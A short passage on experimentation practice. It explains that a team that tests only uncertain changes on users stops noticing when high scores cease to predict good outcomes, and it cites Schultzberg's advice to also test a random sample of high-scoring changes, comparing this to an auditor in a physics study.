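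If a team tests only uncertain changes on users and releases high-scoring ones directly, it won't notice when high scores stop leading to better results. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random sample of the high-scoring changes on users too. The auditor in the physics study had the same problem, having seen only disputed verdicts.
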